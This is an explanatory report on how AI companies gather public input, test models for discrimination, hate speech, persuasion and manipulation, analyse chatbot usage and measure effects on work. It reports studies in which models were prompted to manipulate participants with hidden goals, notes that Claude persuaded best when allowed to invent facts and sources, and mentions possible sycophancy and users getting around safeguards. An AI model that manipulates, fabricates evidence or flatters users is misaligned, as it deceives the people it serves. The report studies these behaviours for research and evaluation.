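
Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the others each have 2 coins and put in both. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6. Three standard rules would divide it as follows:

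| How the rule divides the fund | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| By the number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| By the share of their own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a drawback. Equal division creates a social dilemma because a player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back. Contributions under this rule fell over time. Paying players by the number of coins they contribute keeps the rich player ahead. Paying them by the share of their own coins they contribute rewards the poorer players' effort, but in this example the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets 2.5 back. In the experiments, rich players contributed less under this rule when the others were much poorer.

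The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and to predict how they would vote. A second system then tested rules on these simulated players and learned which rules won votes. New participants then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to use again.

The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against equal division, 61% against payment by coins and 54.5% against payment by share. It had no reliable advantage over payment by share when the starting amounts were most unequal. The researchers also trained 61 former players to divide the fund by hand and paid them £2 for each vote they won. 62% of the voters chose the AI's rule over these players' divisions.

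The winning rule resembles payment by share, but returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. People apparently liked a rule that made up for an unequal start and punished freeloaders. Training the system on accurate simulated players also mattered. When the researchers trained it on perfectly self-interested players instead, it learned to favour the three poorer players and neglect the rich one. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57% of voters preferred the original AI rule.

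These votes are better evidence of what people want than approval of a written statement, because the voters had experienced both rules and the result affected their pay. But the game was simple, and players might have voted differently if they had known which referee was the AI. Koster and colleagues present the method as a way to develop ideas for policies, reject the idea of "AI government", and warn that a system trained to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense. The study tested a research system, and the paper describes no product based on it.

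### Asking the public about the models themselves

Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if the public wrote the list. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals through an online tool called Polis.

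The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and those they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, for example, because the model had no way to do so. That reasoning made sense for a chatbot in 2023 but would make less sense for an agent that can send email.

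To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. For each statement, they multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and kept the statement if the result was at least about 0.72. If everyone in one group supports a statement but only 40% of the other group does, it scores 0.4 and fails, even if the first group is much larger. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares does protect a large minority that votes as a bloc, but a minority too small to form its own group can still lose every vote.

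About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other refused to answer.

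These differences fit the two constitutions, but the researchers had no direct measure of how well a model followed its principles. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, so the sample did not represent all American adults.

Both models were for research, but the project had a small effect on a product. Anthropic reported in its March 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added one principle from this work, about respecting disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The company decided which of the public's ideas to adopt.

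OpenAI began by funding outside teams. In 2023, its "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide what rules AI systems should follow. One team worked on "generative social choice", which selects several statements that together represent a group's opinions proportionally. The Habermas Machine instead looks for a single statement that everybody can accept. The grants paid for experiments and did not commit OpenAI to adopting the results.

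OpenAI later asked the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with the document. OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. These changes could affect every ChatGPT user, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a framework for training and evaluating its models. To show such an effect, OpenAI would have to compare the models' answers before and after the changes.

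## How do companies test for harm to people and society?

Companies also use experiments with paid participants, like those behind the Habermas Machine, to look for harm. More often, they test what a model writes without studying its effect on anyone. They have tested effects on society as a whole much less. Google DeepMind's pre-release tests now cover manipulation. A bad enough result could delay a model's release, but Gemini 3 Pro's result did not.

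### Three layers of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts tests into three layers. Capability tests examine the model itself, including its answers and training data. Human-interaction tests examine what happens when people use it. Systemic tests examine its effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment. The authors, all at Google DeepMind, took the idea partly from safety engineering, where checking each part of a complex system doesn't show that the whole is safe. For example, a hospital alarm that works perfectly won't protect patients if it goes off so often that nurses ignore it.

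Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives false information about a vaccine. In a capability test, researchers would ask it many questions with known answers and count the errors. But the count doesn't show how many people the chatbot would mislead, because a single plausible error could mislead many people, while an absurd one would mislead few.

In a human-interaction test, researchers would compare people's beliefs before and after they talk to the chatbot. They would also check whether people had stopped believing true things. Even a safeguard can mislead people, since labelling some false content as fake can make them trust unlabelled content more, even when it is false.

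At the systemic layer, researchers would measure whether public trust in health information had fallen, or how much false material was circulating. One study that Weidinger and colleagues cite compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in places with more and less access to an AI system. This can show whether people stop contributing to a public source of knowledge when they can ask AI instead.

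### What was missing in 2023?

Weidinger and colleagues also collected every test that they and their reviewers knew had been used on a generative AI system, up to October 10, 2023. They found few or no tests for several kinds of harm, including threats to people's autonomy and damage to the economy. Tests of human interaction and systemic effects were rare. About three-quarters of the tests covered text, only four covered audio, and none covered video.

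Testing had large gaps even for the harms it covered best. The collection included 83 tests for unfair or offensive portrayals of people, but 17% of these were about gender and occupation, such as whether a model assumes that nurses are women. Few tests covered age, disability, religion or social class. The collection may have missed some tests, and it did not include unpublished company tests.

More research on human interaction has appeared since then. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes experiments in which the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities tested 19 models on over 700 political issues, with more than 76,000 participants. Companies have run smaller experiments and begun to study real conversations on a large scale. But such work was still rare in Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers up to 2025.

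### Discrimination in decisions

A capability test can address a social harm without involving any users. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, grant parole or go on a date. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. The researchers varied the person's age (nine values), gender (three) and race (five) in each question, which made 9,450 versions.

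They then looked at the probability *p* that the model gave to "yes". The discrimination score for a group is the average difference in log odds between that group and a baseline, a white man aged 60:

score = ln[*p*(group) / (1 − *p*(group))] − ln[*p*(baseline) / (1 − *p*(baseline))]

A score of 0 means no discrimination. If the baseline man has a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of +1 means the other person has a 73% chance. The researchers used log odds because percentages can hide discrimination near 0% or 100%. For example, if the baseline is 95%, no group can be more than 5 percentage points ahead.

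Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and non-white people over white people. It disfavoured people over 60. Race had a smaller effect when the model could infer it only from a name. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that training meant to counteract racism and sexism may have overcorrected, but they did not test this.

Adding a sentence to the question often helped. When the researchers told the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore the demographic details, the average score fell to about 0.15. A score of 0.15 would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. The model's decisions still correlated strongly with its original ones (about 0.92), so it was not simply giving everyone the same answer.

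The test costs little to run and is easy to repeat on a new model, but it described each applicant in only a paragraph, whereas a real employer might give the model a résumé. The researchers also didn't study what a loan officer would do with the model's advice. They write that a good result would not be enough to justify using a model for such decisions, a use that Anthropic did not allow.

### Who judges what is harmful?

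Many capability tests depend on people's judgment of whether an answer is harmful. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) studied how much those judgments depend on who makes them. STAR is a method for red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Red teamers who choose their own attacks may keep returning to the same few, so the researchers generated instructions that told each person which rule to make the model break, how hard to push and what kind of user to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, such as Black women.

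In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a company model. Two other people rated whether the model had broken the rule, on a four-point scale, and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read their explanations and gave another rating.

Raters who belonged to the group under attack judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, which is not a significant difference. The paper's combined figure for other raters is 30% in the text but 39% in a table, so the separate figures are probably safer to use. Raters from the targeted group were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. A company could therefore measure a lower rate of hate speech in the same model by hiring a less diverse panel.

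The model was not significantly worse towards any single race or gender, but it was more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some groups of non-white women. A company that tested for racial and gender bias separately would have missed this. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, did not look for such combined effects.

STAR gives researchers more control over what they test, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter problems. Weidinger and colleagues compared conversations from STAR with ones that real users had flagged. STAR's attacks were mostly about gender, race and medicine, as the instructions required, while the users' complaints were more often about advice, code and refusals to answer.

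### Can a model change people's minds?

In April 2024, Anthropic published an experiment on persuasion with 3,832 people. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a claim, such as that governments should regulate AI companions. They then read an argument of about 250 words for the claim, written by a person or a version of Claude, and rated the claim again. Most of the 56 claims were on subjects where the researchers expected people not to have firm opinions yet.

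Newer models were more persuasive than older ones of the same class. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, were not significantly less persuasive than those written by people. The human writers could earn a bonus for being persuasive, but they weren't experts. Most readers changed their rating by one point or not at all. As a check, the researchers showed people arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and these had almost no effect.

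Claude was most persuasive when the researchers let it invent facts and sources. Similarly, in the AISI experiments, which used conversations instead of single arguments, training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company that tested persuasion and accuracy separately might not notice this tradeoff.

Anthropic also tried using a model instead of the readers to judge how persuasive an argument was. The model's scores did not match people's reactions well, so automated tests, which are much cheaper, could not replace this experiment.

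### Manipulation with money at stake

Changing someone's mind isn't necessarily harmful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper covers nine Google DeepMind studies that tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The company had already reported some of the results when it released the model in November 2025.

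Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. They gave an initial opinion, then learned more in one of three ways. Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the riskier fund, and was told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive them. The rest read one-sided information cards without using AI.

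The researchers then asked participants for a final opinion and tested whether they would act on it. On policy, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3. On the other subjects, they could ask to see an adviser and put bonus money into the investment or supplement. The funds, supplements and charities were invented, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

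| Subject | Effect on opinions, compared with cards | Signing a petition or seeking advice | Committing bonus money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Larger | More likely | No significant difference |
| Finance | Larger | No significant difference | More likely |
| Health | Mixed | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the health studies, the model with manipulative instructions reversed more people's opinions than the cards did. Without those instructions, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions people already held. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, and the model's safeguards on medical topics may have made it dull to talk to. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't safely assume that a test of American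 voters will predict effects on Indian patients.

The comparison with cards shows that a conversation can be more effective than reading, but it does not show that manipulation is the reason, because the model could also use good arguments. Comparing the two versions of the model is more informative. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing opinions on policy.

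Appeals to fear or guilt may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it used them, and more likely to do so where it attacked other groups. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for having tested many of them. A model may also resort to fear or guilt when a person is already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that companies need to measure both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds. They acknowledge that studying one person and one model at a time only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or whole societies.

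### Why are effects on society so hard to test?

An effect too small to detect in an experiment can matter when many people use a product. Suppose a chatbot leads one user in 1,000 to believe a false claim, and 10% of people would believe it anyway. In an experiment with 5,000 users and 5,000 non-users, about 505 users and 500 non-users would believe it. Chance alone would often produce a larger difference. But among 100 million users, the chatbot would have misled 100,000 people.

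Some effects also take years to appear. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay may do well at first and struggle later, when no chatbot is available. By the time researchers can measure this, the company will probably have replaced the model. Weidinger and colleagues point out that later tests are more accurate than early ones but may come too late to influence how a company builds a system.

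Researchers also need to know what would have happened without the product, which is hard to estimate because a popular product affects almost everyone at least slightly. People who never use a chatbot still read articles and messages that others wrote with one. They may also differ from users in age, income or education, so simply comparing the two groups can be misleading.

A company could release a model in some places before others and compare the results. This is probably the best option for some questions, but the effects seen in a small trial can differ from the effects of wide use. For example, an AI-written job application might help the first few people who send one but help nobody once every applicant does it.

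Even a clear change in society may be hard to connect to a particular company. If trust in news fell next year, the cause might be ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, social media or an election. Each company can see how people use its own products but not its competitors'. Weidinger and colleagues think governments and other outsiders are often best placed to do systemic tests, partly because they can follow public data over long periods. But they note that for many of these tests, outsiders would need the usage data held by companies that run AI products.

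### Can a bad result stop a release?

Weidinger and colleagues argue that tests should have real consequences, which requires results to reach decision-makers while they can still act. Google DeepMind's manipulation test partly meets this standard. In September 2025, the company added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets levels of ability at which a model might cause severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches the manipulation level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2026) says it based its tests on the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

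Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that, in manipulation testing, the model was more effective than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more so than earlier models. It did not reach the alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level for manipulation. The company calls that level exploratory and says it may revise it. The company approved the release because the model had not reached the critical level for any of the risks it tested, including manipulation, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

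Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company can still release a model that reaches the level if safeguards make the risk acceptable. In deciding, it may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if people can get the same abilities elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release makes the next easier to justify.

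The framework also counts only the results of manipulation, not how often a model attempts it. The 8.8% of responses with manipulative tactics would therefore not count against a model unless they helped it change what people believed or did. The 2026 version added lower warning levels for some other risks, such as biological weapons, but none for manipulation.

Other companies have made different choices. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities that the company assesses under its safety framework. Akbulut and colleagues list documents in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI discuss manipulation or related risks. Discussing a risk commits a company to much less than setting a level at which it must act. When Anthropic published its persuasion study, for example, it pointed to its usage policy, which banned using Claude for political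 campaigning and lobbying. Such a policy restricts what customers may do with a model but doesn't affect whether the company releases it.

The studies of discrimination and hate speech have even less connection to release decisions. Tamkin and colleagues published their questions and the sentences that reduced discrimination, but did not propose a score at which Anthropic should withhold a model. Google DeepMind's framework covers only the most serious risks and leaves other harms to the company's general responsibility practices. A model could therefore do badly on a test like STAR without reaching any level in the framework.

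## How do companies study what people do with chatbots?

Tests before release can only check for problems that somebody thought of. Once a chatbot is in use, the company that runs it also has records of what people ask and how the chatbot answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used these records for research, mostly by having AI models read the conversations and report overall patterns. The records show fairly well what people use chatbots for, but much less about how chatbots affect people, so the companies have added interviews, surveys and a randomised trial.

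### How Clio works

Conversations with chatbots often contain private matters, and there are far too many for staff to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's solution, a system in which models read the conversations and researchers see only descriptions of large groups of them. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and also uses it for the Anthropic Economic Index.

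Suppose Marta, who owns a bakery in a small town, asks Claude to help her write to her landlord, Mr Novak. Her oven has broken, and she wants to pay the rent two months late.

Clio first extracts "facets", which are features of a conversation such as its length, language or topic. A simple program can count the messages, but describing the topic requires a model, which is instructed to leave out anything private. For Marta's conversation, the model might write that the user wants help with a letter asking a landlord to delay the rent, without mentioning Marta, Mr Novak or the town.

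Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into *k* clusters, with *k* chosen by the researchers. It starts with *k* points, assigns each summary to the nearest point, and moves each point to the average position of its summaries. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Marta's summary might join several hundred others about deposits, repairs and late rent. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few users.

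A model then reads a sample of the summaries in the cluster and writes a title and description, such as "Write letters to landlords about rent and repairs". Another model checks the description and removes the cluster if it finds private information. Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so a researcher might start at "Writing", open "Formal letters" and find the one about landlords. The researcher can see the cluster's size but can't open Marta's conversation.

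### How far can researchers trust the results?

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects, in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, it got 84% right. Tamkin and colleagues think accuracy was lower partly because Claude was evasive about these subjects, both when writing the conversations and when summarising them.

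Staff also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% accurate. Most of the mistakes were in summaries of long conversations about several topics, which left some of the topics out. If Marta had gone on to ask for a rye bread recipe, her conversation would still have gone into only one cluster. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations with Claude cover more than one topic.

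These tests measured how well Clio identifies topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the results don't cover labels for a user's feelings or Claude's behaviour, which are harder to judge. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one unless the question allows the answer "nothing". Clio also tends to describe minor problems in strong language. For example, Marta's cluster could get a title about "uncredentialed legal advice".

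Clustering the same conversations twice produces different clusters, so a small difference in cluster size may mean nothing. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to get an idea of what the categories contain. The wording of a question can also distort the results, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* says such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

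In Anthropic's own test of the privacy checks on 5,000 conversations, a model found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. In 2026, a team at Imperial College London tried and failed to identify users from descriptions that Anthropic was about to publish. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from a local copy of Clio running on invented medical conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring further protections.

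### Coding on Claude, writing on ChatGPT

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million conversations from October 2024. Building websites and apps was the largest category, at over 10% of conversations. Smaller clusters included interpreting dreams and running games of Dungeons & Dragons.

OpenAI's counterpart is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes it as an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations, done when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. According to National Review, 4.2% of messages were about programming, and about 10% were requests for tutoring or teaching. Writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing messages, people wanted ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change their own text rather than write something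 new.

The difference in programming is too large for method alone to explain, although one study counted conversations, the other counted messages, and they were months apart. Claude and ChatGPT probably attract different people, so a study of either is a poor guide to how people use AI in general. Both studies also left out business customers, so the 4.2% doesn't include programming done through an employer's ChatGPT account.

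### Which values does Claude express?

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Clio's methods to study Claude's side of the conversation. They started with 700,000 conversations from February 18–25, 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on judgment than on facts. Anything that seemed to guide an answer counted as a value, including "clarity" and "patient wellbeing". For example, if someone complains about a job and Claude suggests ways to reshape it, Claude is expressing "personal agency".

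Claude expressed 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23% of the conversations), professionalism (23%) and transparency (17%). Other values depended on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships. Claude supported the user's values in 43% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%, typically when someone wanted harmful or explicit content. In about a third, Claude found no user values to respond to.

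A Claude model did the labelling, and Huang and colleagues point out that it may be biased towards labelling its own answers as helpful. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels they checked, but a reviewer who accepted "helpfulness" as a fair description might also have accepted "flattery". When Claude supported users' values, it repeated one of them back in 20% of cases, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this was appropriate or sycophantic.

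### Emotional support

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it called affective conversations, in which people come to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons. The category included relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. According to ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support*, these made up 2.9% of 4.5 million conversations, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the users hadn't come for that.

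The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that people asked for personal advice in about 6% of the million conversations in a later Anthropic study. That study also counted questions about things like money and careers, so the figure doesn't show that emotional use doubled.

Anthropic also had a model label the feelings people expressed. When tested on texts that people had already labelled, the model correctly labelled 92% of film reviews, which were either positive or negative, but only 68% of tweets, which could also be neutral. The best systems got about 73% of the tweets right, so the task is hard for any model. Even a perfect label would describe only what someone typed, and a person might sound cheerful at the end of a conversation but feel just as lonely the next day.

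### What could a randomised trial add?

If usage data showed that the people who talk to ChatGPT most are also the loneliest, the reason could be that talking to it makes people lonely or that lonely people talk to it more. Collecting more conversations wouldn't show which is true, because both explanations predict the same records.

OpenAI and researchers at MIT combined several methods in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, surveyed more than 4,000 users, and ran a 28-day trial that randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT in different ways. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the trial, in which 981 participants sent or received more than 300,000 messages. The trial measured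 four outcomes, including loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start. If one group is lonelier after four weeks, the difference is probably due to how its members used ChatGPT or to chance. Usage data can't support that conclusion, because people choose whether to use voice or text and what to talk about. Participants in the trial also answered questions about their lives outside the chat, which the company's records don't show.

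The effects of voice conversations depended on factors such as how people felt at the start and how much they used ChatGPT in total. The role of total use is harder to interpret than that of an assigned setting, because lonely people may choose to talk longer unless researchers also control how long people talk. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it could compare different ways of using the chatbot but couldn't show how people would have felt without it.

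The usage data had the advantage of size. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signs. A trial of 981 people may include too few of these users to study, but researchers can find many by searching 3 million conversations.

### How much freedom do people give agents?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026 and includes data on Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Half of the agent's turns, the periods it works before stopping, lasted less than about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, the longest 1 in 1,000 turns lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 they lasted more than 45 minutes. Their length then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users had different habits.

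New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that as people gain experience, they stop checking every step and instead watch for problems and step in when needed. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it. Following the same users over time would help separate these explanations.

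Unlike most of the usage studies, this one included business traffic. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. Claude classified 73% of them as involving a human in some way and only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic could see each action but not the rest of the customer's system, so it couldn't tell, for example, whether a trade was real or part of a test, or whether an employee checked the agent's work later. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the figures are less informative about agents in medicine or finance.

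### Interviews with 81,000 users

Records of conversations rarely show why people want something. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview during one week in December 2025. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, using set questions and generating follow-up questions based on the answers. 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, and Claude sorted their answers into categories.

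Follow-up questions sometimes changed people's answers. People who began by saying they wanted to automate their email often turned out to want more time with their families. The most common main hope was to do better work (19%). The most common worries were that AI is unreliable (27%), that it will harm jobs and the economy (22%) and that people will lose control over their own decisions (22%).

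The same people often had both hopes and fears about AI. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Among people who worried that AI would weaken their thinking, 46% said they had already seen this happen. Teachers were especially likely to say so, presumably because of their students. These reports cover effects outside the chat, but they are people's own impressions, and a teacher may blame AI for a decline that has other causes.

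The participants chose to take part, and they were active users who had already found Claude useful. Anthropic acknowledges this and says that asking about hopes before fears may also have made the answers more positive. Anthropic doesn't offer the interviewer on its business products, so the study left out people who use Claude only through an employer. The finding that 67% of participants viewed AI positively therefore can't be generalized to the public. When Anthropic surveyed Americans in general, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The survey asked a different question, but it shows an attitude that interviews with willing customers could easily miss.

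Anthropic says it may combine answers from interview sessions after March 23, 2026, with summaries of how participants use Claude. This may show more about how people's answers relate to what they do.

### Which findings changed a product?

The clearest examples come from a version of Clio that Anthropic uses for safety work, which has fewer privacy protections. Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

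In one case, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, from many different accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio in October 2024, after releasing a model that could operate a computer. Tamkin and colleagues report that staff used the findings to refine the safety measures, but don't describe the changes.

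Clio also exposed mistakes in the filters for harmful conversations. The filters flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Tamkin and colleagues say that finding such mistakes could help improve the filters, but they don't describe a particular fix.

The other Anthropic studies are less closely tied to the product. Huang and colleagues noticed rare values such as "dominance" and "amorality" in Claude's answers, suspected that users had got around its safeguards, and passed the cases to the company's safety teams. The report on the 81,000 interviews says the answers inform how Anthropic builds Claude, but the follow-up it describes is more research, starting with a study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time.

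## What have the companies measured about AI and work?

OpenAI and Anthropic have studied AI and work in four main ways. Exposure studies estimate which tasks AI could speed up, and performance tests compare AI's work with a professional's. Usage studies count the tasks people bring to AI. They can show that people ask Claude to write code, but not whether anyone hired fewer programmers as a result. Projections calculate what would happen to jobs and wages if AI became more capable and more widely used. Anthropic has also begun to study hiring, starting with its own. Nothing the companies have published shows that AI has caused large job losses, though several studies inside and outside the companies point to weaker hiring of young people.

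### Which tasks could AI speed up?

The best-known exposure study is OpenAI's *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. They called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 both judged whether each task was exposed.

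For some tasks a chatbot would be enough, while others would need extra software built around the model. The study's main measure gives tasks that need extra software half the weight:

exposure = share of tasks a chatbot could speed up + ½ × share that would also need extra software

Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks. If a chatbot could speed up two of them and extra software could speed up another four, which count half, the job's exposure is 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.4, or 40%. About 80% of American workers had jobs with at least 10% exposure, and about 19% had jobs with at least 50%.

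This doesn't mean that 80% of jobs were in danger. The researchers did not try to predict whether a lawyer who can draft contracts in half the time would lose work, take on more clients or go home earlier. The human raters also came from a narrow range of occupations, so they often judged jobs they had never done.

The ratings are old, but economists still use them. Anthropic compared them with its own measure, "observed exposure", which is based on the tasks people already do with Claude. By OpenAI's measure, 94% of computer and mathematical tasks were exposed. Anthropic's measure averaged only 14% across all occupations in 2026, partly because people don't use AI for everything it can do and many use other companies' products.

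### Is the work good enough?

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether models could produce work that a professional would accept. They chose 44 mainly digital occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, from nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their real work, such as drafting a legal brief or a care plan. Each task came with a finished example by a professional.

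Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the model's work with the human example without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the best model was a competitor's, Claude Opus 4.1. Graders judged its work as good as the professional's or better in just under half of cases. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% on the same measure for its own GPT-5.2, and stronger models have followed.

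The models were about 100 times as fast as the professionals and cost about a hundredth as much, but only if nobody checked their work. Suppose a task takes a professional seven hours, checking the model's attempt takes one and a half, and 40% of attempts are usable. The professional checks every attempt and does the whole task themselves 60% of the time, which takes an average of 1.5 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.7 hours. That saves less than a fifth of the time. If 90% of attempts were usable, the average would fall to 2.2 hours. A higher share of usable attempts can therefore matter a lot to an employer, even if the model was already very fast.

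GDPval also gave the model complete instructions and one attempt at each task. At work, people often have to find out what a client wants, notice that a file is missing or persuade a colleague to help, so a model could match professionals on every task in the test and still be unable to do the whole job.

### What do people use Claude for at work?

The Anthropic Economic Index measures how people actually use Claude. The first report was *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing conversations without staff reading them, to match each conversation to a task in O*NET.

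Suppose Marta, the baker with the broken oven, asks Claude why the photos on her bakery's website won't load. A model matches her conversation to one of the nearly 20,000 tasks in O*NET. That is too many to compare at once, so the researchers arranged the tasks in a tree, and the model chooses a broad group first, then narrower ones until it reaches a single task. For Marta's question, it might choose software, then repairing programs, then correcting errors in a program. That task belongs to software developers, so the conversation counts towards computer and mathematical occupations, even though Marta is a baker.

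A model also labels how Marta and Claude work together:

| Pattern | What Marta does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Pastes in the code and asks Claude to fix it | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Keeps pasting in error messages until the page works | Automation |
| Task iteration | Designs a new page with Claude, making changes as they go | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks why photos sometimes fail to load | Augmentation |
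| Validation | Writes her own fix and asks Claude to check it | Augmentation |

In the first report, computer and mathematical tasks made up 37.2% of conversations. Arts and media came second, with 10.3%. The researchers labelled 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. About 36% of occupations had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% had it in three-quarters.

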